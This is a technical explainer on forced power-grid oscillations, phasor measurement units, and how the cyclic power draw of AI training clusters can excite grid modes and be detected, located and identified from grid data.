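# Detecting forced power-grid oscillations and tracing them to AI computing loads

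## Grid oscillations, phasor measurements and the power cycle of AI training

A power grid joins hundreds or thousands of generators that spin in step, so the voltage everywhere on it alternates at the same 50 or 60 cycles per second. The power flowing between its regions always swings back and forth over seconds, usually by too little to matter but occasionally by enough to trip equipment or break the grid apart. These swings are called oscillations. A natural oscillation is the grid's own response to a disturbance, such as the sudden loss of a generator, and it normally dies away. A forced oscillation lasts as long as a periodic outside input drives it, and it occurs at the input's frequency or at whole multiples of that frequency, called harmonics.

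Most of the forced oscillations that grid operators have seen came from faults at power plants, such as a sticking steam valve or a badly set controller, and operators have built instruments and software to detect these oscillations and trace them to the plant. Data centers that train large AI models now also vary their power demand in regular cycles, even when all their equipment is working properly. Can the same tools locate a training cluster, and could operators use them to show that the load is training AI?

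On January 11, 2019, a power plant in Florida caused the kind of oscillation these tools are meant to detect. A bad connection corrupted a voltage reading that a steam turbine's controls relied on. The controls registered an imbalance that did not exist and shut the turbine's intercept valves. Output dropped, the valves reopened, output climbed back, and the false imbalance returned. This cycle repeated about every four seconds (0.25 Hz) for 18 minutes. The plant's output swung by about 200 MW from peak to peak, according to *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019), the inquiry by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's grids. Power flows as far away as New England swung by about 50 MW.

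### Modes, damping and resonance

A power grid can be modeled as a row of heavy weights on a smooth floor, with springs joining neighboring weights. The weights stand for generator rotors and the springs for transmission lines. Shoving one weight makes the whole row wobble. This irregular-looking wobble is a sum of simple patterns, called modes, each with its own frequency. In the slowest mode, the left half of the row moves against the right half. In a fast one, two neighboring weights move against each other while the rest hardly move.

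A grid of *n* generators has *n* − 1 modes, according to WECC's *Modes of Inter-Area Power Oscillations in the Western Interconnection* (2021). WECC, the Western Electricity Coordinating Council, oversees reliability for the Western Interconnection, the single synchronous grid that serves western Canada and the western United States. By that count the West has thousands of modes, but generators in distant regions swing against each other in only a handful of them. These inter-area modes usually lie between 0.1 and 1 Hz. The frequency of a grid's modes rises when less spinning mass is online.

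Friction makes the wobble die away. After a single shove, a lightly damped mode of frequency *f* follows the curve *A*·e^(−2πζ*ft*)·cos(2π*ft*), where *A* is the initial size of the swing and ζ is the damping ratio. After each cycle, the swing is e^(−2πζ) times its previous size, which is 53% when ζ is 10% and 73% when ζ is 5%. WECC's rule of thumb is that the oscillation is gone after about 1/ζ cycles, so a 0.25 Hz mode with 5% damping needs 20 cycles, or 80 seconds. WECC regards damping of 10% or more as safe. A ratio below 5% typically warrants investigation, and one below 3% probably calls for corrective action, according to NERC's *Recommended Oscillation Analysis for Monitoring and Mitigation Reference Document* (2021).

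The mode shape gives the relative size and phase of the swing at each place on the grid. A node is a dividing line between two groups of generators that swing in opposite directions, where the grid barely swings.

If a hand pushes one weight at a steady rhythm instead of shoving it once, the row settles into moving at that rhythm. Friction doesn't stop the motion, because the hand keeps supplying energy. If the rhythm is far from the frequency of any mode, the motion stays small and mostly near the hand. If it is close to the frequency of a lightly damped mode, each push adds to the motion left over from the last, an amplification called resonance, and the far end of the row may swing too. NERC's *Interconnection Oscillation Analysis* (2019) gives three conditions for resonance: the forcing frequency is near a mode's frequency, the mode is poorly damped, and the source is located where it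 participates strongly in the mode. NERC classes the resonance as strong when all three hold.

The Florida turbine met only two of the conditions because the mode it excited was well damped. In November 2005, a much smaller oscillation had a larger effect relative to its size. A failed control valve at a plant in Alberta produced a 20 MW oscillation at 0.27 Hz, close to the frequency of a mode of the Western grid, and the power on the lines between Oregon and California swung by 200 MW.

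A load's effect on an oscillation mode depends on its location, as a generator's does. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) points out that a given megawatt of load affects a mode in proportion to the mode's participation at that location, which is high where the swing is largest and low near a node. Two identical training clusters could therefore have very different effects on the wider grid, and the size of a distant oscillation alone is a poor guide to the size of its source.

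### What a phasor measurement unit reports

The ordinary telemetry of a control room, SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), updates every two to four seconds. That is fast enough to watch a plant start up but nearly useless for watching a four-second cycle. If readings come every four seconds, the cycle looks flat because each reading lands on the same point of the swing. Readings every three seconds show a false swing of twelve seconds. An instrument must take more than two readings per cycle to follow an oscillation at all, and many more to measure it well. According to NERC, a number of past oscillations went unnoticed because of this limit. Some control rooms did see the Florida event on SCADA, but it was unusually large and long.

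A phasor measurement unit (PMU) samples the voltage and current waveforms at one place, typically several thousand times a second, and converts them into phasors, each consisting of a magnitude and an angle. A voltage of the form √2·*X*·cos(2π*f*₀*t* + φ), where *f*₀ is the grid's 50 or 60 Hz, has a phasor with magnitude *X* and angle φ. The PMU reports its phasors 30, 60 or 120 times a second. Even the rate of 30 per second gives 120 readings per cycle of a 0.25 Hz oscillation. PMUs are much worse at measuring oscillations of many cycles per second, so engineers use direct samples of the waveform for those.

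Each report also carries a time stamp, usually from GPS, which is why the data are called synchrophasors. The common clock matters as much as the speed because it lets engineers compare measurements from Alberta and Arizona and see which region leads, or whether the two move in opposite directions. Voltage and current phasors from the same line also give the power flowing through it, which helps engineers trace an oscillation to its source.

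PMU coverage is uneven. The West had more than 500 PMUs by 2021, and North America has thousands, but most belong to the companies that own the transmission lines and power plants. These owners often share only some of their measurements with the regional operator. Whether there is a PMU near a given data center depends partly on chance, or on what the utility asked for when it connected the customer.

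### The named modes

Engineers learn a grid's modes from PMU data in several ways. Load changes randomly all day, and the grid's modes show up as peaks in the spectrum of the resulting fluctuations. In the West, operators can also disturb the grid on purpose by briefly switching on a 1,400 MW braking resistor near Chief Joseph Dam in Washington State. A gentler test varies the power on a long direct-current line, the Pacific DC Intertie, by a 20 MW pseudorandom signal for 10 to 20 minutes. A 20 MW signal is useful even on a grid whose summer load reaches 180,000 MW, which suggests that a training cluster's power swings might be detectable too, although engineers running the test have the advantage of knowing exactly what signal they sent and when.

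The Western entries below follow WECC's 2021 review. The Eastern and Texas entries come from NERC's 2019 analysis of recorded disturbances. The damping ratios for each Eastern mode are based on only two or three events.

| Grid | Mode | Frequency (Hz) | What swings against what | Damping ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | North-South A | 0.20–0.30 | Alberta against the rest | Above 10% with the main Alberta tie in service |
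| Western | North-South B | 0.35–0.45 | Alberta against British Columbia and the northern states, and these against the southern states | Typically 5–10% |
| Western | East-West A | 0.35–0.45 | Colorado and eastern Wyoming against the rest | Apparently high |
| Western | British Columbia (probably two modes) | 0.50–0.72 | Not settled | Little known |
| Western | Montana | 0.70–0.90 | Montana against the rest, chiefly the Pacific Northwest | 10–15% |
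| Eastern | Northeast–South | 0.16–0.22 | The Northeast against the South Atlantic states | 8–13% |
| Eastern | Northeast–Northwest–South | 0.23–0.24 | New England, the Midwest and the South Atlantic states against one another | 12–13% |
| Eastern | Northwest–South | 0.29–0.32 | Mainly north against south | 13–20% |
| Texas | North–Southeast | 0.62–0.73 | North Texas against south Texas | 7–11% |

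The mode names here are WECC's. NERC's 2019 analysis swaps the letters of the two North-South modes, so its "Mode B" is the slow one, near 0.25 Hz.

The Western list draws on decades of study that followed a blackout in August 1996, when a growing inter-area oscillation helped split that grid into four islands. *Characterizing the Oscillatory Properties of Bulk Electric Systems* (Trudnowski, Follum and colleagues, 2025) has since characterized the Western modes again from several years of PMU data and from simulations. The Eastern modes are less settled. The Eastern network is a dense mesh, and its mode shapes are more complicated and change with the pattern of power flows. *Eastern Interconnection Wide-Area Oscillation Assessment and Study Report* (Fan, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) used 21 months of measurements from 144 PMUs and tracked modes at about 0.22, 0.35 and 0.45 Hz. These match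 NERC's list only at the lower end.

A mode's frequency also changes through the day. *Online Tracking of Two Dominant Inter-Area Modes of Oscillation* followed two Eastern modes continuously for over four months and found daily patterns in them. A load that cycles at a fixed frequency could therefore be close to a mode at some hours and further from it at others, and its effect on the grid would change even though the load had not.

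### The power cycle of a training cluster

Training a large model consists of repeating one step, the training iteration, many times. In each iteration, thousands of chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), process their shares of a batch of examples and draw high power. They then exchange results, and draw less power while memory transfers and network traffic dominate. In tightly synchronized training, the chips wait for the exchange to finish before they start the next batch, so their power draw rises and falls together.

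A conventional data center lacks the regular power cycle of AI training. It serves web pages, database queries and searches for many unrelated users, so while one server speeds up, another slows down. If the power draw of each of 10,000 servers varies independently by a typical amount *s*, their total varies by only about √10,000 × *s*, or 100*s*. If the servers vary in step, the total varies by 10,000*s*, a hundred times as much. Real facilities fall between these extremes, but a training cluster is much closer to varying in step.

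The length of a training iteration determines which part of the grid the power cycle affects. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) puts the iteration cycle typically at 0.1 to 1 Hz, which is the range of the inter-area modes. Faster fluctuations within the computing phase can reach 5 to 59 Hz, where the concern is that they could twist turbine shafts at nearby power plants. However, some computing and communication phases last only milliseconds, and *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* places the resulting fluctuations above the inter-area range.

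After the Florida event, NERC advised turbine engineers to avoid control timers that repeat at 0.16 to 0.33 Hz in the East, 0.24 to 0.42 Hz in the West, or 0.6 to 0.75 Hz in Texas. AI training iterations affect the grid in much the same way as these timers, and a four-second iteration repeats at 0.25 Hz, which is within both the Eastern and Western bands. *Grid-Aware Assessment of Forced Oscillations from Spatially Distributed Large Loads* (2026) treats the cycle of computation and communication as a forcing input that can excite the oscillation modes of a whole interconnection.

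Unlike a broken valve, a training cluster oscillates during normal operation. Its cycle can last as long as the training job runs, which gives an investigator far more data than 18 minutes of a failing turbine would. But no alarm goes off at the site, there is no failed part to find, and a daily oscillation may come to look like normal background variation.

### Detecting, locating and identifying

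Finding a training cluster from grid measurements takes three steps, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. The first is to detect a sustained oscillation and measure its frequency and size. The second is to locate the plant or load driving it. The third is to identify what that plant or load is doing to produce the oscillation.

In Florida, several control rooms noticed the oscillation while it was happening, some because power plants called to report that their generators were swinging. The operators' shared hotline was out of order, most of their tools could not locate the source, and they confirmed the source only several hours after the oscillation had stopped. It stopped because staff at the plant causing it shut the turbine down, before they knew why its valves were moving. Identifying the cause, a failed connection in a cabinet, required people with access to the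 plant.

Identification is harder in one respect for a data center, because tracing an oscillation to the point of interconnection, where the facility joins the transmission grid, does not establish that AI training caused it. Chatterjee and colleagues note that data centers with no AI training can also oscillate when the controls of their power electronics are badly set or interact with one another.

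Asking a facility's owner is currently the more direct way to learn what the facility does. In its May 4, 2026 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), NERC advises transmission planners to collect information on what each large computing facility is for, such as AI training, inference (running a finished model) or cryptocurrency mining. It also advises transmission owners to install fault recorders at these loads. NERC issued the alert after observing sudden load reductions and significant oscillations that develop within seconds, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026). Grid companies had to report their progress by August, but the recommended actions are voluntary, and the alert sets no penalty for skipping them.

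Reliability coordinators, which oversee the grid across the territories of many utilities, already detect and locate oscillations together with the transmission operators that run the lines. They rely on transmission owners for much of the data. Some have built their own tools, such as the software that ISO New England, the region's grid operator, uses to trace the flow of oscillation energy back to its source.

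In the West, a standing committee, WECC's *Oscillations Analysis Work Group*, works on these methods. Its members come from utilities, grid operators, national laboratories and universities, and include an engineer from ISO New England. Under WECC's *Oscillation Analysis Work Group Charter*, the group writes guidelines for detecting oscillations and locating the sources of forced ones, tests real-time software, analyzes events and helps members exchange data. Outsiders cannot easily repeat its work, because it may meet in closed session, as scheduled for December 1, 2026, and a data-sharing agreement governs some of its sessions. None of the duties in the charter concerns what customers use their power to compute.

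## How large a grid oscillation a training cluster can cause

An investigator can estimate the size of a training cluster's signal before searching grid data for it. To do this, they split the cluster's power swings into separate frequencies and multiply each part by the grid's response at that frequency. The arithmetic is standard, but public measurements of the swings are scarce.

### Measured power swings

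*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA (2025), is the most useful public record of a large training job's power draw. It reports measurements from racks of NVIDIA H100 GPUs during a full-scale job. Each GPU's draw can drop from close to its rated maximum to close to idle, as often as once a second or as rarely as once every few tens of seconds, depending on the scale of the job. Most of the energy in the measured spectrum lies between 0.2 and 3 Hz, which includes most inter-area modes and faster swings between neighboring power plants.

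*EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a battery-backed power supply for GPU racks, analyzes a trace based on the same recording and emphasizes a slower pattern. The largest dips come about 22 seconds apart, producing a prominent spectral peak near 0.045 Hz, well below the inter-area modes. The two descriptions are compatible because a short dip that repeats every 22 seconds also has strong harmonics at higher frequencies.

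Newer measurements add little about jobs of this size. The example fine-tuning run (further training of a finished model) in *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a dataset of GPU power traces, used only four H100s. Its trace shows the shape of the power cycle but almost nothing about how closely 100,000 chips stay synchronized.

Most estimates of the total swing multiply the swing of one GPU by the number of GPUs. An H100 GPU draws up to 700 W, and about 100 W when idle. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) divides the 600 W difference by 0.9 to allow for power-supply losses, which gives 667 W per GPU at the grid connection, or 66.7 MW for 100,000 GPUs. Jensen and colleagues suggest that a job on 50,000 GPUs might fall from 35 MW to 7 MW, a slightly smaller swing of 560 W per GPU.

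Other researchers assume much shallower dips. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) uses earlier GPU measurements to set the average drop at 30%. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) shows a trace that steps between 50% and 100% of rated load once a second, and cites reports of swings between 10% and 100%. A cluster whose chips draw 100 MW at full power could therefore swing by 30 to 90 MW, or less if its owner has installed equipment to smooth the load.

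### From a power swing to its frequencies

The simplest model of a training cluster is a square wave that jumps between a high and a low power level. Any repeating wave is a sum of sine waves at the repetition frequency (the fundamental) and its harmonics. For a square wave that swings by Δ*P* from peak to peak and spends a fraction *d* of each cycle at high power, the *n*th harmonic has the amplitude

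*A*ₙ = (2Δ*P*/*n*π)·|sin(*n*π*d*)|.

A square wave that swings by 100 MW and spends equal time at each level has a fundamental with an amplitude of about 64 MW, a third harmonic of 21 MW, a fifth of 13 MW, and no even harmonics. Amplitude here means the distance from the average to the peak, so the fundamental alone swings by 127 MW. This is more than the square wave's 100 MW because the harmonics flatten the fundamental's peaks.

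Training iterations often spend more time computing than communicating. Chaudhary and colleagues use *d* = 0.8 for ordinary dense models, which reduces the fundamental of a 100 MW swing to 37 MW but adds a second harmonic of 30 MW. A brief dip spreads its energy over an even wider range of frequencies. If the dips that recur every 22 seconds lasted two seconds each, their fifth harmonic, at 0.23 Hz, would be 70% as large as their fundamental and would lie within the range of the slow Eastern and Western modes. A cluster may therefore disturb inter-area modes even if its iteration frequency or spectral peak is outside the inter-area band.

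A cluster's power takes time to rise and fall, so its harmonics are weaker than those of a square wave. For a wave whose power changes by Δ*P* at a limited rate *r*, *Grid-Aware Assessment of Forced Oscillations from Spatially Distributed Large Loads* multiplies each square-wave harmonic *n* by sin(*x*)/*x*, where *x* = π*nf*Δ*P*/*r* and *f* is the repetition frequency. If a 100 MW swing repeats every four seconds and takes one second to rise or fall, its fundamental shrinks by only 10%, while its third harmonic shrinks by 70%. Transitions that take a few hundredths of a second make almost no difference at these frequencies.

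Iterations also vary in length. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses simulated power traces to examine how this variation changes the spectrum. If each iteration's length varies independently by a typical fraction σ, the timing errors add up and widen the sharp spectral line at frequency *f* to about 2πσ²*f*. Ko and Zhu's model sets σ at 10%, which makes a 0.25 Hz line about 0.016 Hz wide.

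Slower changes shift the frequency of the whole spectral line. An iteration can't finish until the slowest GPU does, so one overheating chip or congested network link can slow the entire job. Kimpson and colleagues cite measurements in which such faults cut throughput by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes over a day shift throughput by another 1–2%.

### The grid's response to one load

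*Grid-Aware Assessment* also gives the second half of the calculation, from load power to grid frequency. Its model tracks the angle and speed of every generator rotor. A change in load leaves each generator with a surplus or shortage of power, which changes its rotor's speed at a rate that depends on the rotor's inertia. The transmission network then acts on the rotors like the springs in the row of weights, and damping acts like the friction.

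When the load varies as a sine wave, every part of this model eventually varies at the same frequency. The transfer function *H*(*f*) describes this response with one complex number at each frequency for each pair of a load and a measuring point. Its magnitude is the frequency deviation at the measuring point per megawatt of load swing, and its angle is the phase difference between the deviation and the load swing. To find the response to a square wave, an engineer multiplies each harmonic's amplitude by the magnitude of *H* at that harmonic's frequency, shifts its phase by the angle of *H*, and adds the resulting sine waves.

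The transfer function is itself a sum with one term per mode, and close to a lightly damped mode one term dominates. For that mode, the rotor-angle swing equals the static response (the shift that a constant load of the same size would cause) multiplied by

1/√((1 − *r*²)² + (2ζ*r*)²),

where *r* is now the forcing frequency divided by the mode's frequency and ζ is the damping ratio. When the two frequencies match, this factor becomes 1/(2ζ), which is 10 for 5% damping and 5 for 10% damping.

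Each mode's term also has a separate multiplier for location, which Krajacic and colleagues write as a product of two factors. One is how strongly a load at that location drives the mode, and the other is how strongly the mode changes the measured quantity. Either can be close to zero, so a PMU that records frequency near a node of the mode barely registers the oscillation even when the cluster is well placed to drive it. NERC's three conditions for strong resonance correspond to *r* being close to 1, ζ being small, and the factor for the load's location being large.

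The location of the fluctuating loads can change the size of the oscillation considerably. In a model of the Australian grid with seven such loads, *Grid-Aware Assessment* obtained severity measures of 0.034 to 0.050 Hz when every load had the same swing. Shifting the fluctuation toward less sensitive locations reduced the measure to about 0.02 Hz.

### A worked example

This table is for a 100 MW square wave with equal high and low phases, on a grid with one mode, at 0.25 Hz with 5% damping. About 150,000 H100s would produce such a wave under Chaudhary and colleagues' assumptions. In the last column, "equivalent constant load" is the steady change in load that would shift the rotor angles as far as the oscillation does at its peak.

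| Iteration length | Component | Frequency (Hz) | Amplitude (MW) | Amplification | Equivalent constant load (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | Fundamental | 0.25 | 64 | 10 | 637 |
| 2.5 s | Fundamental | 0.40 | 64 | 0.64 | 41 |
| 12 s | Fundamental | 0.083 | 64 | 1.1 | 72 |
| 12 s | Third harmonic | 0.25 | 21 | 10 | 212 |

The 12-second cycle excites the 0.25 Hz mode far more than the 2.5-second cycle does, although its own frequency is further from 0.25 Hz and lies outside the usual inter-area range. The largest oscillation on the grid would then have a period of four seconds, and an investigator who took that as the iteration length would be wrong by a factor of three. The weaker oscillation at 0.083 Hz would suggest the correct length of 12 seconds.

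A model by Chaudhary and colleagues can turn these numbers into power flows. It treats the grid as two groups of generators joined by one line, with the cluster in the first group. The swing in the line's flow is the last column of the table multiplied by *B*, the second group's share of the grid's kinetic energy. If the groups are equal, the four-second cycle makes the flow swing by about 320 MW on either side of its average, several times the cluster's own swing. The cluster supplies only the energy that damping removes each cycle. The rest of the oscillation's energy passes back and forth between the spinning masses of the two groups.

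In this model, the swing on the line does not depend on the grid's total inertia, while the frequency deviation shrinks as inertia grows. On a very large grid, the flow between regions may therefore be a more sensitive measure than frequency, though a real interconnection has many parallel lines that share the swing. The choice of quantity also affects how sharp the resonance looks. The table's 0.40 Hz response is about 1/16 of the resonant response in rotor angle but about 1/10 in frequency, because frequency is the rate at which the angle changes, so a faster swing of the same angle produces a larger frequency deviation.

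The tenfold amplification is close to a worst case for this mode. If the mode drifts from 0.25 to 0.27 Hz during the day while the cluster stays at 0.25 Hz, the amplification falls to about 6. If a slow GPU lengthens the iteration so that the cluster's frequency falls to 0.20 Hz, the amplification falls below 3. Random variation (jitter) of 10% in iteration length reduces the typical resonant swing by only about a fifth. It widens the cluster's spectral line to 0.016 Hz, which mostly fits inside the band, about 0.025 Hz wide, where a mode with 5% damping responds strongly.

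Resonance also takes time to build. The swing grows in proportion to 1 − e^(−2πζ*ft*), where *f* here means the mode's frequency. In this example, it reaches 95% of its final size after about 38 seconds. Training jobs run for days or weeks, so even a job that often changes pace could spend many long periods at full resonance.

### Comparison with recorded oscillations

The Florida oscillation of January 11, 2019 gives a rough check on these figures because investigators knew the size of both the source and the distant response. Power flows in New England swung by about a quarter as much as the output of the Florida plant that caused the oscillation. According to Choukse and colleagues, the oscillation grew quickly and then leveled off, as a forced response should.

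The Eastern mode near 0.24 Hz has a damping ratio of 12–13%, so it amplifies a swing at 0.25 Hz three to four times. If the 100 MW square wave in the worked example had replaced the turbine at the same place and on the same day, its 127 MW fundamental would have changed power flows in New England by about 32 MW. The 66.7 MW swing of 100,000 H100s that spend 80% of each iteration computing would have changed them by about 12 MW. Choukse and colleagues warn that the synchronized part of a large training job could be much larger than the Florida source.

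Responses have been stronger in the West. In the Alberta event of 2005, power on the California–Oregon Intertie, the lines between the two states, swung by ten times as much as the source. In January 2022, a battery plant in Southern California caused 200 MW swings on the same lines. A battery plant connects to the grid through power electronics, as most of a data center's load does, and has no turbine or heavy rotor. The event shows that a source of this kind can cause power swings on one of the West's main transmission paths, hundreds of miles away.

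The Alberta ratio of ten is 40 times the Florida ratio of one quarter. Most of that difference comes from damping, frequency and location, and the rest from the choice of lines. An estimate for a cluster is similarly uncertain unless the investigator knows the state of the grid at the time. Still, the fundamental component of the load from 100,000 H100s has an amplitude of about 25 MW, comparable to the 20 MW test signal on the Pacific DC Intertie. The test signal is spread over many frequencies, while a steady training job concentrates its power in a few.

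### Simulated grids with AI loads

Several groups have added AI loads to standard test grids, simplified networks that researchers share to compare results. Chaudhary and colleagues used a 39-bus model of New England with 6.1 GW of load and one inter-area mode, at 0.6 Hz (a bus is a point where lines, generators or loads connect). They asked how many H100s could train in step without moving the grid's frequency by more than 50 mHz, which is just inside a limit used in the Eastern Interconnection.

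At resonance, with an iteration of 1.67 seconds, the limit was 66,900 GPUs for a damping ratio of 3%, 111,500 for 5% and 222,900 for 10%. Lengthening the iteration to two seconds raised the 5% limit to 423,500. However, doubling the iteration to 3.33 seconds would put the load's second harmonic at the mode's frequency, and the same formula then gives a limit of only about 138,000. These figures come from a closed-form calculation that assumes a perfect square wave between full power and idle, so a real job of the same size should cause a smaller oscillation. The test grid is also much smaller than a real interconnection. On a grid with ten times the kinetic energy and the same mode, the same cluster would move the frequency a tenth as far.

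Krajacic and colleagues tested the harmonic effect in a time-domain simulation. The simulated grid had two areas joined by a weak link, and it had a 0.62 Hz mode with 4.2% damping. The data center's computing load swung by 100 MW peak to peak. Forcing at 0.20 Hz and 0.12 Hz, which put the third and fifth harmonics respectively close to the mode's frequency, produced large oscillations, though smaller ones than forcing the mode directly, as the formula predicts.

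The same simulations show where the linear formula starts to fail. The strongest response came at 0.621 Hz for a 50 MW swing, at 0.602 Hz for 100 MW and at 0.571 Hz for 150 MW. At the largest swing, a slight change in forcing frequency made the oscillation jump to a much larger size. In a separate four-bus model with a very weak grid connection, raising the swing from 140 to 160 MW made the voltage collapse, even though the local mode had a damping ratio of 24.5%. For moderate swings in that model, the linear formula agreed with the simulation to within about 2%. The formula is therefore useful for estimating a signal that investigators must search for, but unreliable for judging whether a very large signal is safe.

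The largest simulated oscillations come from Ko and Zhu. They placed seven 1 GW data centers in a 179-bus model of the Western grid with 60.8 GW of load, and treated 20% of each data center's capacity as fluctuating AI work. The main training jobs cycled at 0.5 to 1.5 Hz. Frequency at the worst-affected generator swung by about 0.2 Hz from peak to peak, and by more than 0.4 Hz when Ko and Zhu halved the generators' inertia. Three 1 GW data centers in a 140-bus model of the Northeast produced a swing of about 0.1 Hz.

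These figures are poor forecasts for the real grid because the Western model was unstable. It had unstable modes at 0.85, 1.06 and 1.44 Hz before any fluctuation was added, so its oscillations would grow after any small disturbance. Most of the real Western modes in WECC's review are faster or slower than these, and those with known damping are stable. Load and frequency did move together closely near 1 Hz, which supports the paper's view that the data centers drove that part of the swing, but the model's instability amplified it.

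Comparisons within the model are more informative. Oscillations grew when the training frequencies clustered in a narrow band near an unstable mode, and when three larger sites replaced the seven smaller ones at the same total load. The match between the load's frequency and a mode mattered more than inertia. Replacing some generators with renewable plants reduced inertia, but it also removed the unstable mode near 1 Hz, so the largest swings became smaller.

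*Managing Risks from Large Digital Loads Using Coordinated Grid-Forming Storage Network* (Kundu, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) uses load profiles from a real computing cluster at MIT. The profiles were scaled up to peak at about 1.5 GW, roughly 8% of the test grid's load, and two such loads were placed in different areas of a 68-bus network. The loads set off oscillations at the dominant inter-area modes. Because the profiles are more irregular than a square wave, the result suggests that a load does not have to repeat perfectly to excite these modes. However, the scaling assumes that the load of a cluster larger than a gigawatt would vary by the same proportion as a small cluster's, which no public measurement has tested.

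### Several clusters at once

As long as the grid responds in proportion to the load, the oscillations from several clusters simply add. Two clusters with the same cycle length produce, at any one place, sine waves of amplitudes *a*₁ and *a*₂ with a phase difference φ between them. The combined amplitude is

√(*a*₁² + *a*₂² + 2*a*₁*a*₂cos φ).

Krajacic and colleagues studied a five-area grid with two data centers in the same area. When the data centers cycled in step, the voltage oscillation at the most affected bus was roughly twice what a single data center caused. When one ran half a cycle behind the other, the oscillation was about 3% of the single-data-center level.

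Clusters in different areas can partly cancel each other's oscillations even when they cycle in step, because the grid delays their effects by different amounts. Moving the second data center to one distant area put the two responses 152° apart at one bus and made the oscillation there smaller than a single data center would cause. Moving it to another area put the responses 57° apart at the same bus and made the oscillation larger. The pattern differed at other buses. A single PMU could therefore record a weak oscillation while two large clusters were driving a strong one elsewhere.

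Separate training jobs will rarely have exactly the same cycle length. If one cluster cycles at 0.250 Hz and another at 0.252 Hz, they drift in and out of step every 500 seconds, and their combined oscillation grows and shrinks as they do. With many independent clusters at nearly the same frequency, the typical total grows as the square root of their number. Seven equal clusters would usually cause about 2.6 times the oscillation of one, but seven times as much in the rare moments when all of them aligned.

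The frequencies and phases of load swings greatly affect how much fluctuation a grid can tolerate. *Grid-Aware Assessment* calculated how far each of several square-wave loads could swing above and below its average if grid frequency deviations had to stay within 0.02 Hz. With four loads in the 39-bus system, each could swing by 21.6 MW when all shared the worst frequency and phase. Each could swing by 68 MW when frequencies and phases were random and deviations could exceed 0.02 Hz about 5% of the time. With seven loads in the Australian system, the corresponding limits were 13.6 and 60.3 MW.

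Ko and Zhu found that spreading data centers across the Western model made oscillations worse than grouping them did, because the dispersed sites reached more of the unstable modes. But the comparison favored grouping because they put the group in a zone that took little part in those modes. Grouping the clusters at a sensitive location could well have produced the opposite result.

The timing of separate data centers may also be linked. According to Choukse and colleagues, a single synchronized job can run across several data centers on the same grid. These sites would share one cycle length for as long as the job ran, with fixed phase differences between them, so the grid would carry a single steady oscillation with several sources.

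## Choosing instruments and measuring points

No single grid instrument suits the whole range of a training cluster's power variations, from dips 22 seconds apart to fluctuations at up to 59 Hz. Above a few hertz, PMUs understate the size of many oscillations and report some at the wrong frequency. Direct waveform recordings avoid these errors but take up more storage and are harder to obtain.

In principle, even SCADA can follow the slowest part of the cycle, because readings every two to four seconds give five to eleven points in 22 seconds. But readings every four seconds would miss about half of all two-second dips.

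Chatterjee and colleagues, most of them at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), tested the limits of PMUs in their April 2026 report. They wrote it for NASPI, a program that promotes advanced grid measurement with funding from the US Department of Energy (Jenkins, *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers*, 2026).

### How a load swing appears in the waveform

The current flowing into a data center alternates at the grid frequency *f*₀, which is 60 Hz in North America. When the load's power rises and falls Δ*f* times a second, the height of the current wave rises and falls with it:

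*x*(*t*) = *X*₀·[1 + *k*·cos(2πΔ*ft*)]·cos(2π*f*₀*t*),

where *X*₀ is the average height and *k* is the relative size of the swing. Multiplying out the two cosines gives three steady waves:

*x*(*t*) = *X*₀·cos(2π*f*₀*t*) + (*kX*₀/2)·cos(2π(*f*₀ + Δ*f*)*t*) + (*kX*₀/2)·cos(2π(*f*₀ − Δ*f*)*t*).

The first is the ordinary 60 Hz current. The other two are sidebands, one below 60 Hz and one above. They are interharmonics, meaning their frequencies are not whole multiples of 60 Hz. A 10 Hz load swing produces sidebands at 50 and 70 Hz, and a four-second training iteration produces them at 59.75 and 60.25 Hz. If a load averages 100 MW and varies smoothly by 20 MW in each direction, *k* is 0.2 and each sideband in the current is 10% as large as the 60 Hz current. The sidebands in the voltage are much smaller, because generators across the grid hold the voltage nearly steady.

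A phasor leaves out the 60 Hz alternation and keeps only the wave's amplitude and phase angle. The two sidebands therefore appear in PMU data as one oscillation at Δ*f*. This makes slow oscillations easy to see, whereas separating a component at 59.75 Hz from the far larger one at 60 Hz in the raw waveform would require a recording many seconds long.

### Guaranteed bandwidth and aliasing

The international standard for PMUs, IEC/IEEE 60255-118-1, defines two classes: P class, which responds quickly, and M class, which is better at rejecting interference at frequencies near 60 Hz. To certify a PMU, testers make the amplitude or angle of a test wave oscillate and check that the reported phasor differs from the true one by no more than 3% of the true phasor's size.

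For a P-class device, this guarantee runs from 0.1 Hz to 2 Hz or one-tenth of the reporting rate, whichever is lower. For an M-class device, the upper limit is 5 Hz or one-fifth of the reporting rate, whichever is lower. Raising the reporting rate from 30 to 60 frames per second extends neither guarantee, because both classes have already reached their 2 Hz and 5 Hz caps at 30. Vendors may state a wider tested bandwidth, such as 11.8 Hz, but few do.

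A P-class PMU thus covers the first eight harmonics of a four-second iteration, and an M-class PMU covers the first 20. For a one-second iteration, the P-class covers only the first two and the M-class the first five. The higher harmonics show how sharply the power changes and how the iteration divides between computing and communication, so PMU data preserve the shape of long iterations better than that of short ones. The frequency of the 22-second cycle is below the tested range, but its sidebands are so close to 60 Hz that the PMU's filter hardly affects them.

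The reporting rate also limits which frequencies a PMU can represent at all. A stream of *F*ₛ frames per second can represent oscillations only below *F*ₛ/2, or 15 Hz for a 30-frame PMU. A faster oscillation that gets through the PMU's filters appears at a false frequency,

*f*_alias = |*f*_true − *nF*ₛ|,

where *n* is the whole number that brings the result below *F*ₛ/2.

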